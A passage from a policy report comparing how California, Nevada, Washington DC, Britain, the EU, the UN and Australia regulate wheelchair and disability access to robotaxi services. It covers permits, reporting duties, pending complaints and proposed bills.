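| California: only adults may charter a robotaxi | Public Utilities Commission | Fines or suspension, if the commission agrees with a union's complaint | Complaint against Waymo pending |
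| Nevada: accessible ride on request | Nevada Transportation Authority | Reversal of the company's approval, which one petitioner wants | No known ruling on the petition |
| Washington, DC: robotaxi bill | Departments of Transportation and For-Hire Vehicles | An order to stop operating, for threats to public safety | A council committee rejected the bill in November 2026 |
| Washington, DC: taxi and ride-hailing bill | Department of For-Hire Vehicles | Fines for long delays and uncompleted accessible trips | Final vote expected on 15 December 2026 |

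### California's choice in 2020

Two California agencies license robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads. The company then applies to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing, for permission to carry passengers. From 2018 the commission ran pilot programmes in which companies could give rides but not charge for them.

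On 19 November 2020 the commission voted to allow fares and shared rides. Many participants in the proceeding had argued for universal design, and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund had published a checklist of features, from the ride-hailing app to ramps and door handles. The commission set no accessibility standards, but it added a goal of extending the technology's benefits to all Californians, including people with disabilities. It also required each company to file a Passenger Safety Plan describing how it would provide accessible service, and let companies decide what counted as accessible.

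Two transport researchers at the University of California, Davis, warned in Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* that this could lock in vehicles designed mainly for people without disabilities, and that later modifications would be expensive and prone to failure. The researchers saw the decision as a compromise between the light regulation that companies wanted and the firmer rules that cities and advocates wanted.

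The commission had a reasonable case for waiting, but only on wheelchair securement. Nobody in 2020 could sell an operator a docking system that a wheelchair user could operate without help, and a detailed standard might have required the wrong design. The commission could still have required apps that work with screen readers, or a way for deaf passengers to reach support staff, because the technology for both already existed. It could also have set a date for reconsidering wheelchair access.

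The warning about vehicle design has largely come true with the newer vehicles from Waymo and Zoox. But scrutiny by California's regulator may have encouraged Waymo to offer human-driven accessible vans through its app in San Francisco and Los Angeles, although these are also two of the company's biggest markets.

### What the companies have to report

To make up for the lack of standards, the commission planned to use data to monitor companies' progress towards each of its goals (CPUC, 2020). Operators file quarterly reports that give the time, date, census tract and occupancy of each trip, the miles their cars drive empty, details of electric charging, and the availability and volume of wheelchair-accessible rides. The reports are public, but a company can ask the commission to redact parts of them.

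If a report showed wheelchair users waiting much longer than other riders, the commission and the public would know, but no Californian robotaxi standard limits the wait or the gap between the two groups. To enforce an improvement, the commission would have to argue that the company had broken its own safety plan, or write a new rule. The company's main incentive to improve is the risk of bad publicity.

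Reports of completed trips also leave out people who have stopped requesting accessible rides, so a low number of these rides does not prove that demand is low. A survey of disabled residents would help show how many have stopped.

The California Public Utilities Commission tightened its reporting rules in November 2024, mainly to improve the evidence on safety. It required every operator to report a collision to the commission and to NHTSA within one day (CPUC, 2024), but no comparable deadline applies to reporting that a disabled passenger could not get a ride.

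### Approvals without access conditions

The 2020 decision faced its first big test on 10 August 2023, when the commission approved paid driverless service by Waymo and Cruise across San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), several blind people spoke in favour, while several wheelchair users objected that the cars could not carry them and that human taxi drivers could help them in and out. The same disagreement divided the Washington hearing three years later.

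Companies can now expand without a vote of the commissioners. Staff approved Waymo's latest expansion on 14 August 2026, under the criteria set in 2020 (CPUC, 2026). Waymo had applied in January and added to its application in May. The approval lets it cover more of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026). Staff could check that Waymo had a safety plan, but had no accessible-vehicle requirement to apply.

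The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit over safety in October 2023, and the company withdrew its service from the state. The state's Public Utilities Commission does not appear to have punished any operator for poor service to disabled people, probably because it has set no binding standard for that service.

California cities cannot approve or refuse robotaxis in their own areas. Several asked for that power in 2020, but the California Public Utilities Commission declined because it feared a "patchwork of local regulations" that would complicate trips between cities. In the *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and the county's transport authority asked the commission to reconsider. San Francisco later challenged Waymo's 2023 approval in court and lost.

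The dispute has now reached San Diego, where local transport officials are asking for more control after a ban on Waymo's cars on Californian freeways and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Local control could help disabled passengers if a city used it to require accessible rides, but it could also leave a blind passenger with a service that stops at the city boundary. A statewide minimum that cities may exceed would probably suit disabled passengers better.

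### The rulemaking that began in 2025

On 28 August 2025 the commission opened a new proceeding, R.25-08-013, to update its robotaxi rules. CPUC (2025) invited companies, consumer groups and transit agencies to take part so that the result would reflect a range of views on safety, innovation and accessibility. CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules* lists the topics as partnerships with ride-hailing companies, privately owned automated cars, children travelling alone, shared rides, customer support, purpose-built vehicles, airports and several administrative matters, but does not include accessibility.

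Disability groups could still raise their concerns under some of these headings. Customer support in a driverless car has to work for passengers who cannot hear or speak, and a purpose-built vehicle is the best opportunity to provide a wheelchair space. But the commission had not asked directly about wheelchair access, so companies did not have to address it.

On 4 September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker published a draft decision, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), on five administrative topics: exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, changes to the conditions in which cars may operate, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The commission could vote on it from 8 October. In early December, the commission voted 5–0 to stop requiring its own approval for robotaxi rides at airports, though each airport must still agree, according to *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale,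 2026). Because the draft covered airports, the commission has probably adopted it, perhaps with changes.

For people who cannot drive, where an autonomous vehicle picks them up at an airport matters as much as whether it is allowed to serve the airport. If passengers can reach the pickup point only by shuttle or train, they have to board an extra vehicle, and blind passengers have to find their way between the two. Because airports can still refuse access, they could insist on a step-free, well-marked pickup point close to the terminal.

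The draft treats purpose-built vehicles the same way the federal exemptions do. Charter companies in California have to pass a 19-point inspection that includes windscreen wipers, mirrors, driver's seat adjustment and the speedometer. Zoox's vehicle has none of these, so the company needed an exemption. The draft says operators need no exemption for equipment that state and federal law do not require on their vehicles.

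This correction is sensible, but it only removes items that were there for the driver. A driverless car needs other checks, such as whether its doors open by hand when the power fails and whether its help button connects a deaf passenger to someone who can reply in text. Adding them would cost little, since companies must inspect their vehicles anyway.

### Children riding alone

Parents have been sending children out alone in robotaxis, and the commission has not yet decided on what terms that should be allowed. In a 2025 draft order, it described the practice as "explicitly disallowed by existing Commission regulations and carrier terms of service". Waymo disputes that the regulations prohibit it. The 2020 decision requires companies to ensure that only people aged 18 or over can charter their service, and Waymo reads this as a limit on who may book, so that a parent could book a ride for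 a child to take alone.

The Service Employees International Union, some of whose members drive for ride-hailing companies, filed a complaint against Waymo in March 2026. CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) sets out the dispute. The union argues that Waymo broke the adults-only clause, took business from its members, and put the members and their children at risk. It wants financial penalties, additional requirements and the suspension of Waymo's permit. Waymo admits that minors have ridden alone but denies that this broke the rules. It also argues that the union cannot complain on behalf of ride-hailing drivers, because some of them have carried unaccompanied minors in breach of the commission's regulations.

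The clause's wording favours Waymo, because chartering a vehicle normally means hiring it, regardless of who rides in it. Its purpose favours the union, because a clause that stops a 15-year-old from booking a car but lets an eight-year-old ride in it alone would protect children very little. The commission's 2025 description also supports the union, although a remark in an order opening a new proceeding does not settle what an older rule means.

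The complaint case can settle only what the existing rule means and whether Waymo broke it. Final briefs were scheduled for 23 December 2026. If that schedule holds, the presiding judge must decide within 60 days, by about 21 February 2027. Any new rule has to come from the separate rulemaking, where the commission asked in April 2026 what qualifications, reports and safety measures robotaxis should need before carrying an unaccompanied minor. The Track 1A draft leaves that question to a later decision.

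The rulemaking is urgent whichever side wins the complaint. If Waymo wins, then until the rulemaking ends, children could travel on a parent's booking without rules written for them. If the union wins, families would have to wait for new rules before using a service that some already rely on.

California's rules for ride-hailing drivers who carry minors, which the commission adopted in December 2024, offer a starting point for robotaxis. They include background checks, driver training, live tracking by parents, and safety procedures at pickup and drop-off. Live tracking would be easy to apply to robotaxis. Background checks and training could apply to remote support staff, who may be the only adults a frightened child can speak to. Drop-off is the hardest part, because there is no driver to check whether the right adult is waiting. The company could require the adult to confirm through an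 app before the doors unlock, but it would also need a plan for when no adult comes.

The rule affects disabled people both as parents and as passengers. A blind parent cannot drive a child to school, and a teenager with epilepsy may never be allowed to drive. Some children will need more help than others, so a single minimum age would be a poor test of who can ride alone. The federal exemption for Zoox bars unaccompanied children under eight, and California could set a higher minimum age.

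### Nevada's duty to supply a ride

Nevada has a clearer requirement than California. Fitzgerald reports that Nevada law requires driverless car companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle when a passenger requests one. Few companies have such vehicles, so most contract with human-driven services. The duty applies whether a company buys cars or vans, so it covers robotaxi saloons that federal law exempts from the equivalent-service test.

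In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority allowed Waymo to deploy 1,000 driverless vehicles in the Las Vegas area and also approved Tesla and Aviari. Waymo had no contract for accessible rides in the state, so Kelsey Brickl argued in a petition that its launch broke Nevada law. She chose Waymo because Tesla had announced that it was developing an accessible vehicle and Uber had a small share of the driverless market. It was unclear whether Tesla or Aviari was providing accessible rides.

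Waymo replied that it would "comply with applicable Nevada accessibility requirements" but did not say when or how. Its help page tells wheelchair users in Las Vegas to phone a local cab company. "Provide" more naturally means that the company arranges the ride and remains responsible if it doesn't come. Waymo could argue that the phone number directs passengers to an accessible vehicle, but wheelchair users could already call a cab before Waymo arrived, so the law would require almost nothing if a phone number were enough.

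The petition may fail on procedure before anyone decides that question. Fitzgerald reports that state law allows people 15 days to petition for a reversal. That period began on 20 August, and Brickl filed on 26 August. The authority told Fitzgerald that it did not have to respond to petitions after making a decision, but did not explain why the 15-day provision would not apply. It does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

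If the authority is right, a passenger would have to object before a company was approved, often too early to know whether it would arrange accessible rides. The authority could avoid this by asking for the signed contract with the application. That would cost a large company little, and inspectors could then test the service by requesting rides.

The Nevada duty also sets no standard for the quality of the ride, including the higher fares and longer waits that Brickl complains about. A company could meet the duty with one van for all of Las Vegas. A useful rule would also compare waits, fares and hours, as the federal test does.

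### The District of Columbia's robotaxi bill

Washington's bill tried to settle most of these matters in advance. Councilmember Charles Allen introduced it in May 2026, and more than 80 people and organisations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July. Allen published a revised version dated 9 November, but the committee he chairs voted it down three days later. Rogers calls the bill the most comprehensive framework at city or state level and doubts that other places will copy it.

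The revised bill would have limited each operator to 200 vehicles and the whole city to 800. It would have required operators to start adding wheelchair-accessible automated vehicles to their fleets by 1 January 2032, or 18 months after the Department of For-Hire Vehicles certified that one had entered commercial service elsewhere in the United States, whichever came first. By 2034, wheelchair-accessible vehicles would have had to make up 20 per cent of each fleet.

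For example, if an accessible robotaxi entered service in Phoenix and the department certified it on 1 January 2029, operators in Washington would have had until 1 July 2030 to add accessible vehicles. If no company had produced one, the 2032 deadline would still have applied. Paid service in Washington was unlikely to begin before 2028, so ordinary robotaxis could have operated there for about four years at most before operators had to add accessible ones.

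Companies often say that no suitable vehicle exists, and the early trigger would have ended that excuse once somebody built one. But it could also have discouraged an operator from introducing an accessible vehicle in another city, since doing so would have brought forward its own deadline in Washington. Competition would have limited this risk, because one company's launch would have brought forward the deadline for all the others.

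A bigger problem would have arisen if no company had met the 2032 deadline. The council could have postponed it, as legislators often do, or enforced it and left blind passengers without the service. Companies expecting a postponement would have had less reason to invest. The bill could have addressed this by making companies pay for accessible rides, at a rising rate, until they met the target.

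In any case, 20 per cent of an operator's 200 vehicles is only 40. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and maintenance keep at least a third of a fleet off the road, which leaves each operator about 27 accessible vehicles across the city's eight wards, or three or four per ward.

The Department of For-Hire Vehicles would also have had to eliminate the difference in waiting times between wheelchair users and other passengers across taxis, ride-hailing and robotaxis. The bill let the Department of Transportation stop an operator immediately, but only for an imminent threat to public safety. Rogers mentions no fine for missing the 20 per cent target, so the city would probably have had to enforce it through operators' permits.

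Passengers would have gained one protection of their own, a ban on operators forcing customers into arbitration. Disability groups have also sought such a ban from Congress.

### Money for disabled travellers

The robotaxi bill would have charged operators $750 per vehicle for a permit and 7.5 cents per mile. After the city had covered its costs, half of the remaining money would have gone to public transport. For the first three years, the other half would have been split equally between retraining ride-hailing drivers and improving transport for disabled people, and after that it would all have gone to accessibility.

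If all 800 vehicles had each driven 50,000 miles a year, the mileage fee of 7.5 cents would have raised $3 million a year. Before the city's costs, disabled travellers would have received $750,000 a year at first and $1.5 million later, enough for some accessible vans and subsidised rides but not for a new transport system. The vehicle cap also limited the fund, because a smaller fleet drives fewer miles.

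The original version, published in May, would have charged 15 cents a mile, $5 million for a permit and $1 million to apply. The revised version cut the application fee to $15,000. Lower fees make it easier for smaller companies to enter, including any that specialise in accessible vehicles, but they also raise less money for the fund.

### The taxi and ride-hailing bill that advanced

In early December 2026 the council gave first approval to another bill, the For-Hire Passenger Service Reform Act, which Councilmember Brianne Nadeau introduced. It would replace the city's rules for taxis and for services such as Uber and Lyft. Writing on behalf of two disability organisations that support the bill, Davidson (2026) describes how it would affect disabled people in *AAPD and DREDF Welcome D.C. Council’s First Vote on For-Hire Transportation Accessibility*.

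The bill would require ride-hailing and dispatch companies to let passengers request, track and pay for accessible rides on the same platforms as everyone else. It would set service standards for delays and cancellations, with possible fines for excessive delays and for each accessible trip a company fails to complete. It would also prohibit drivers and companies from refusing wheelchair users or people with service animals, charging them extra, or making them bring an attendant. Federal law already forbids much of this, but under the bill a city department could act on a complaint without waiting for the Justice Department to sue.

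A penalty for each missed trip is much easier to enforce than California's goals or Nevada's general duty, because the company has a record of each passenger's booking and the department can check whether the ride took place. The standard would also apply to people who already travel by taxi, so its effects could appear within months. Its strength will depend on the size of the fines and how long a delay must be to count as excessive.

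The bill would put a 25-cent surcharge on each trip in a vehicle that is not wheelchair-accessible. The money, along with some registration fees, would go into a fund to buy, convert and maintain accessible vehicles, help drivers with costs and subsidise disabled people's rides. The fund's grants matter more than the surcharge itself, which would do little to change what drivers buy. A driver making 5,000 trips a year would avoid $1,250 in surcharges by switching to an accessible van, but that is unlikely to cover the van's extra cost.

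The two bills overlap but do not depend on each other. Allen's bill, which failed, would have allowed paid robotaxis in Washington and set conditions for them. Nadeau's would work without robotaxis, and the council can still pass it. The two would have complemented each other fairly well, because Allen's would have required the Department of For-Hire Vehicles to close the gap in waiting times, and Nadeau's would give the department standards, fines and a fund it could use to try.

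If the council passes only Nadeau's bill, wheelchair users will gain enforceable rights against human-driven services and guide-dog users will gain another way to challenge refusals, but neither group will get robotaxis. A later robotaxi law could require operators to meet the same service standards, using human-driven vans until an accessible driverless vehicle exists. Companies would then have a duty to wheelchair users from the start rather than years later.

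### Fair service between districts

Allen's bill would also have required operators to move their vehicles among all eight wards according to demand, so that waiting times and availability did not differ too much between wards.

Demand is a poor guide to where cars should go. Suppose residents of one ward request 1,000 rides a day and residents of another ward of the same size request 100. If cars were distributed in proportion to requests, the busy ward would have ten times as many, and passengers in the quiet ward would wait much longer. Some would stop requesting rides, so measured demand there would fall further. A rule limiting the difference in average waits would break this cycle, though cars would spend more time idle or driving empty.

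The bill used demand to decide where cars went and named equal waits as the aim, so the regulator would have had to choose between them when they conflicted. A limit on waits would be easier for residents to understand and for the city to check from operators' records. It should include a separate limit for accessible vehicles, because even with three or four of them in each ward, a wheelchair user could wait far longer than a neighbour.

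California has no comparable rule for robotaxis, but its trip reports identify the census tract, so researchers could examine whether poorer areas get fewer rides. However, a tract may have few trips because residents cannot afford the fare, prefer the bus, or find that the car takes too long to arrive. Waiting times and unfulfilled requests would distinguish these explanations better than completed trips.

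## What do Britain, the European Union and other countries require?

Britain requires every company with a permit for driverless passenger services to publish what it does for older and disabled people, but does not require it to carry them. European Union law covers the booking app and how the car drives, but has few rules on how a passenger gets in. Australia's binding transport standards date from 2002, and China leaves accessible taxis largely to local governments. None of these rules clearly requires a company to run a car-sized robotaxi that someone can enter in a wheelchair.

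### A permit in place of a taxi licence

Part 5 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) created a permit for carrying passengers in self-driving vehicles, or in vehicles a company is testing with the aim of making them self-driving. Each permit specifies the area, vehicles, period and any conditions. While a company operates within its permit, the law does not treat its vehicles as taxis, private hire vehicles or buses. The government's guidance for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), explains that the older licences may be difficult and cumbersome for such services.

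Most of the Act will take effect in the second half of 2027, but the government brought Part 5 into force on 15 May 2026 so that small pilots could start sooner. The Vehicle Certification Agency judges whether a car can drive itself safely. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides on permits for taxi-like services in England and bus-like services across Great Britain. Scottish and Welsh ministers decide on permits for taxi-like services in their own countries.

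DVSA cannot grant a taxi-like permit without the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). If a council refuses because the cars cannot carry wheelchair users, for example, the application fails. The authority has six weeks to reply. If it misses that deadline or refuses without giving written reasons, the Act treats it as having consented.

The Act sets no criteria for consent, so a council may refuse because of concerns about access, and the company has no specific right of appeal. But the council cannot attach conditions, so it has to negotiate any commitments with the company before DVSA formally requests consent. Bus-like services need consent only where a public body controls the bus network through franchising, which in March 2026 meant London and Greater Manchester. Elsewhere, DVSA consults the highway authorities most affected,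 but they have no veto.

The *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* set out the procedure for permits. They limit a permit to five years and specify how a company renews it, how DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw it, and who may share information. A House of Lords committee drew the regulations to the House's special attention, according to UK Parliament's record of them (2026). The accessibility duties are in section 87 of the Act.

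### What section 87 requires

Before granting a permit, DVSA must consider how far the permit is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide these services for older or disabled passengers. Once it has considered this, DVSA could still grant a permit that would add very little to that understanding. Because the duty concerns understanding rather than service, a company could contribute by paying blind people to test its app and publishing the results, without ever carrying a wheelchair user.

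Learning is a reasonable aim for a pilot, since nobody in Britain has run a driverless taxi service long enough to know what goes wrong. If every applicant uses ordinary cars rather than wheelchair-accessible vehicles, however, the pilots will produce plenty of evidence on apps and drop-off points but almost none on ramps, docking or emergency exits for people who cannot walk. DVSA could avoid this by treating at least one wheelchair-accessible vehicle in each fleet as strong evidence that operators will learn from the pilot.

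Section 87 also makes it a condition of every permit that the holder publish reports on its service, including the steps it takes to meet the needs of older or disabled passengers and to safeguard passengers generally. A holder that fails to publish breaches its permit, and DVSA can issue a compliance notice or a fine. The condition sets no minimum number of steps, so a company that had done little could comply by publishing a short, truthful report.

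### What people wanted in the reports

The government consulted on the scheme between 21 July and 28 September 2025 and received 169 replies. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), 84 came from individuals, 25 from local authorities and eight from non-profit organisations. On accessibility, 125 respondents said what they expected permit holders to publish.

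Respondents wanted figures on how many journeys disabled people made, how long passengers waited and how often a ramp or lift was used. One local authority asked for the success rate of automatic ramps and the reliability of spoken and visual information. Others asked for summaries of disabled passengers' complaints, details of staff training, yearly targets, and the age of passengers, especially those over 65. Another local authority wanted each company to name the disability groups it had consulted and show what it changed as a result. Some respondents also worried that the software might not recognise mobility aids.

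After the consultation, the government changed the regulations only to let emergency services receive more information about the vehicles. It passed the ideas on accessibility reporting to the people writing its guidance and to a new advisory panel. It expects the published reports to give basic figures such as the number of vehicles, miles and journeys, and suggested they might list complaints by category.

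As in California, counts of completed journeys would leave out people who got no ride. If a company reported 500,000 journeys, 1,000 of them by wheelchair users, the figures would not show whether another 1,000 wheelchair users had asked for a car and not got one. Under the guidance for applicants, companies are already expected to tell DVSA about trips they failed to start or complete. A permit condition could require them to publish those figures separately for passengers who need an accessible vehicle, at little extra cost.

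The government acted more firmly on safeguarding than on accessibility. It made one safeguarding demand a condition of every pilot permit, but did not do this for any accessibility demand beyond the report itself. Under that condition, any safety driver in a taxi-like vehicle carrying passengers will have to hold a taxi or private hire licence, which involves an enhanced criminal record check. The government also promised not to let the scheme become a loophole. Respondents had listed other dangers when there is no safety driver aboard, including strangers getting into someone else's car, passengers left stranded, and children travelling alone. To address these, the Department for Transport relies mainly on companies' own plans and on guidance that it will revise as the pilots go on.

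### The guidance and the panel

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), published on 31 March, tells applicants what DVSA expects. An applicant should submit an accessibility plan and show:

- that disabled people can use the booking system
- how passengers can contact the company, for example by app, message or talking to an adviser
- how passengers with mobility impairments get in and out, including in an emergency
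- how the service provides for assistance dogs

The company should also investigate every problem that a disabled passenger reports with these arrangements. DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* lists accessibility among the headings every applicant must complete.

The guidance is not law, though, and it sets no standard for an acceptable answer. An applicant could answer the question about getting in and out with either "wheelchair users can book a human-driven van" or "wheelchair users cannot use this service". DVSA can refuse an applicant who gives the second answer, but it is not required to.

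Another part of the guidance will probably make accessible vehicles less likely during the pilots. Vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval yet, because the approval rules assume that a human drives. This rules out most purpose-built robotaxis for now, so companies will use adapted production cars, which have the least room for a ramp and a wheelchair space. A converted van that keeps its driving controls could still qualify.

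In April 2026 the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, announced the Accessibility Advisory Panel to Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (Lightwood, 2026). The panel advises the department on accessibility and helps to develop further guidance. It has no statutory basis, so ministers need not follow its advice. It will probably have its best chance to influence the service when permits are renewed. The department plans to grant the first permits for only 12 to 18 months, and the panel could recommend conditions for the next round once the first reports come out.

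### How the Equality Act applies

Taxi law protects disabled passengers by placing duties on the drivers of licensed vehicles, so it does not fill gaps in a robotaxi's permit. Under the Equality Act 2010, a driver who refuses a passenger because of an assistance dog commits an offence, unless the driver has a medical exemption. Since 2022, taxi and private hire drivers have also had to help disabled passengers who can travel in the car, without charging extra. A permitted robotaxi has no driver, and under section 83 of the *Automated Vehicles Act* it is not a taxi or private hire vehicle "for any purpose".

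Buses have the same problem. Ministers have used the Equality Act to require wheelchair access on buses and coaches that carry more than 22 passengers on scheduled services. That power covers only "public service vehicles", which the Act defines by reference to a 1981 law. Section 83 of the Automated Vehicles Act excludes permitted vehicles from that definition. Read literally, the law would let a permitted 40-seat driverless bus run without the ramp that an ordinary bus on the same route must have. Parliament probably did not intend this, and an operator hoping for public contracts would be unwise to try it.

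The Equality Act also generally bans discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, and requires them to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. But for transport by land, the disability provisions apply only to listed kinds of vehicle, including taxis, private hire vehicles and public service vehicles. A permit holder could argue that its car is not a listed kind. A court might well resist an interpretation that gave passengers less protection than they have in a minicab, and ministers could settle this by adding permitted vehicles to the list. The booking app and call centre are easier cases because they look like ordinary services.

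Even where the duty to make adjustments covers a vehicle, it does not require the operator to add a ramp, change the vehicle's other physical features or buy a different kind of vehicle. It might require a company to give a slow passenger more time to board.

In March 2024 a committee of MPs considered adding a chapter on automated passenger services to the Equality Act. According to TheyWorkForYou's record of the debate, *Clause 85* (2024), the proposed clause would have let ministers make regulations on information for disabled passengers. Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act, as passed, gives them no such power and leaves the matter to permit conditions.

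The table shows what a permit holder could do without breaking the permit scheme.

| What the company does | Does it break the scheme's rules? |
|---|---|
| Publishes no report on disabled passengers | Yes |
| Publishes a report that shows it has done very little | No |
| Runs only cars that nobody can enter in a wheelchair | Only if a permit condition requires accessible vehicles |
| Charges extra for an assistance dog | Only if a permit condition forbids it |
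| Abandons a promise in its accessibility plan | Only if a condition covers the promise, or the change needs DVSA's approval |

Permit conditions could close most of these gaps without a new law, because they can impose obligations as well as limits. DVSA could adapt the taxi drivers' duties for driverless cars and include them in every permit. The company would have to accept assistance dogs, charge disabled passengers no more than others, and send an accessible vehicle on the same terms when its own cars cannot carry someone. It could already provide that accessible vehicle by using human-driven vans. The government argues against fixed rules because every pilot will differ. That is a good reason not to require a ramp, but a ban on extra charges would suit any pilot.

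### The cars in London

Britain has a permit for driverless taxis, but London's first automated ride service did not use it. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to take over. At that point, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

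TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The service started with 12, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers, according to Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026). The cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es, an ordinary electric model. Passengers offered one can switch to a conventional car before it arrives, and pay nothing extra if they accept, according to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026).

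The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that the vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible. The companies propose to run them later without drivers, so there would be no driver to help older or disabled people get in. The Assembly's committee was also unconvinced by the plans to protect passengers who are assaulted, fall ill or travel under coercion.

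For now, passengers in the Wayve cars have the full protection of taxi law. A driver who turned away a guide dog would commit an offence, and the driver must help a passenger who can transfer from a wheelchair to the seat. Those duties will end when the company removes the driver and moves to a permit, unless DVSA replaces them. Guide-dog users may still gain overall, because there will be no driver to refuse the dog, but passengers who need physical support would lose both the driver's help and their legal right to it.

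TfL's consent is the strongest means of preventing this. The committee wants TfL to require clear plans on accessibility before it consents, and would eventually like the government to give TfL the licensing power. But by October 2026 TfL had not published its guidance on consent or given a date for it. Anonymous sources had told the *Financial Times* that the lack of guidance was holding up the launch of driverless services. Kersley found the causes more complicated, including infighting at TfL and the limits of the technology. Publishing the guidance would help both sides, since a company choosing cars for London next year does not know whether TfL would refuse consent for an inaccessible fleet.

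Giles reports that some disabled campaigners see driverless taxis as a distraction from the greater need to make public transport accessible.

### The European Union: the app and the driving, with a gap between

European law regulates robotaxis through separate sets of rules on vehicles, services and passengers, but none of them covers a wheelchair user who wants a car-sized robotaxi.

Before selling a vehicle model in the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official certificate that the model meets EU requirements. Regulation 2019/2144 requires buses that have standing room and carry more than 22 passengers to be accessible to wheelchair users. It has no such requirement for cars or small shuttles, so a ten-seat driverless shuttle could get approval without a ramp. American federal law is stricter and requires any new ten-seat shuttle that a private transport company buys for a fixed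 route to be accessible.

In 2022 the European Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426, the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They cover how the vehicle drives, how it handles failures and how the manufacturer proves that it is safe. Passengers must have a way to request a stop and, where the safety design relies on remote staff, to call them through an "audio/visual interface". The rules do not spell out that this interface must work by sight alone for deaf passengers and by sound alone for blind passengers. They also set no requirements for boarding in a wheelchair or securing one.

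The European Accessibility Act, a directive that EU countries have applied since 28 June 2025, covers selected products and services. Its transport provisions cover air, rail, water and bus travel, but not taxis. But the Act also covers online sales to consumers, so a robotaxi company that sells rides through an app probably has to make the app accessible, unless it is a very small business. Because the Act excludes information screens built into vehicles, a blind passenger in Hamburg or Zagreb could have a right under the Act to an app that can be read aloud, but not to a car touchscreen that can.

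The EU's passenger-rights laws cover planes, trains, ships, buses and coaches, but not robotaxis. The bus and coach regulation bars carriers from refusing passengers because of disability, but allows a refusal when the vehicle's design makes it physically impossible to carry the person. Even if the regulation covered robotaxis, a company could use that exception to refuse the passengers its design had left out.

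Germany's passenger transport act has a guideline that operators with 20 or more taxis, or vehicles for pooled rides on request, should make 5 per cent of them accessible. The guideline does not mention ordinary private hire cars, so whether it applies to a robotaxi fleet depends on the kind of service that the local authority licenses. Companies choosing between licences would have a reason to prefer one for private hire.

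In 2020, before any of these technical rules existed, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its 20 non-binding recommendations included preventing discrimination in who gets a service and reducing the greater danger that some road users face, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted a related idea, that software must not weigh people by personal characteristics when it has to choose between lives. That rule forbids deliberate preferences, which few engineers would want to program, but it doesn't address a detector that misses children more often than adults.

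### The United Nations' driving rules and its disability convention

A United Nations forum in Geneva writes vehicle regulations that many countries share. Under a 1958 agreement, a country that adopts one of these regulations accepts approvals granted by other countries that have adopted it. A regulation on automated driving systems was still a draft in March 2026, when the British guidance for pilot schemes appeared. The guidance uses the draft as a basis for judging how a system drives, how it interacts with its users, what data it records and how its developer manages safety. It does not cite the draft on accessibility and relies on the permit application instead.

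The needs of disabled passengers fit most obviously under the draft's requirements on safe interaction between the system and its users. An assessor could hardly call an interaction safe if a blind passenger cannot tell that the car has stopped in a live traffic lane. But the draft refers to users in general, so each assessor decides which users to include in tests. A government that wants stronger requirements for disabled passengers will probably have to set them in the service permit, because it has promised to accept other countries' approvals of the vehicle.

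Article 9 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN adopted in 2006, requires governments to take appropriate measures so that disabled people can use transport and other services open to the public on an equal basis with others. Governments must also ensure that private companies consider accessibility. For information technology, the article calls for accessible design at an early stage, so that accessibility comes at minimum cost. The case for proactive inclusivity in autonomous vehicles is similar.

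Britain, the EU, Australia, China, Japan and Singapore have all joined the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it. A committee in Geneva reviews each country's reports and can criticise, but it cannot fine a government or stop a company. In Britain, a passenger cannot sue a robotaxi operator under the Convention. In practice, it is useful to campaigners, who can ask a minister how a permit scheme without an accessible vehicle meets Article 9, which covers accessibility.

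### Australia

Of the places compared here with Britain, Australia has the clearest binding transport standards, although they were not written for driverless cars. The Disability Standards for Accessible Public Transport took effect in 2002 under the Disability Discrimination Act. They cover trains, trams, buses, ferries and taxis, with detailed requirements for ramps, doorways, wheelchair spaces and information. They also require taxi booking networks to get accessible vehicles to passengers as quickly as other taxis. This resembles the American equivalent-service test, but it applies even when a network's other cars are saloons.

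A robotaxi service could argue that it is not a taxi network, much as ride-hailing companies distinguish themselves from taxis. No court appears to have decided whether a driverless service counts as a taxi network. If the standards apply, a company with five-minute waits for its ordinary cars and 40-minute waits for accessible ones would breach them.

Enforcement of the standards is weak because no inspectorate checks compliance. A passenger can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle the dispute, and can then go to the Federal Court at some financial risk. People who stopped using taxis years ago are unlikely to do either.

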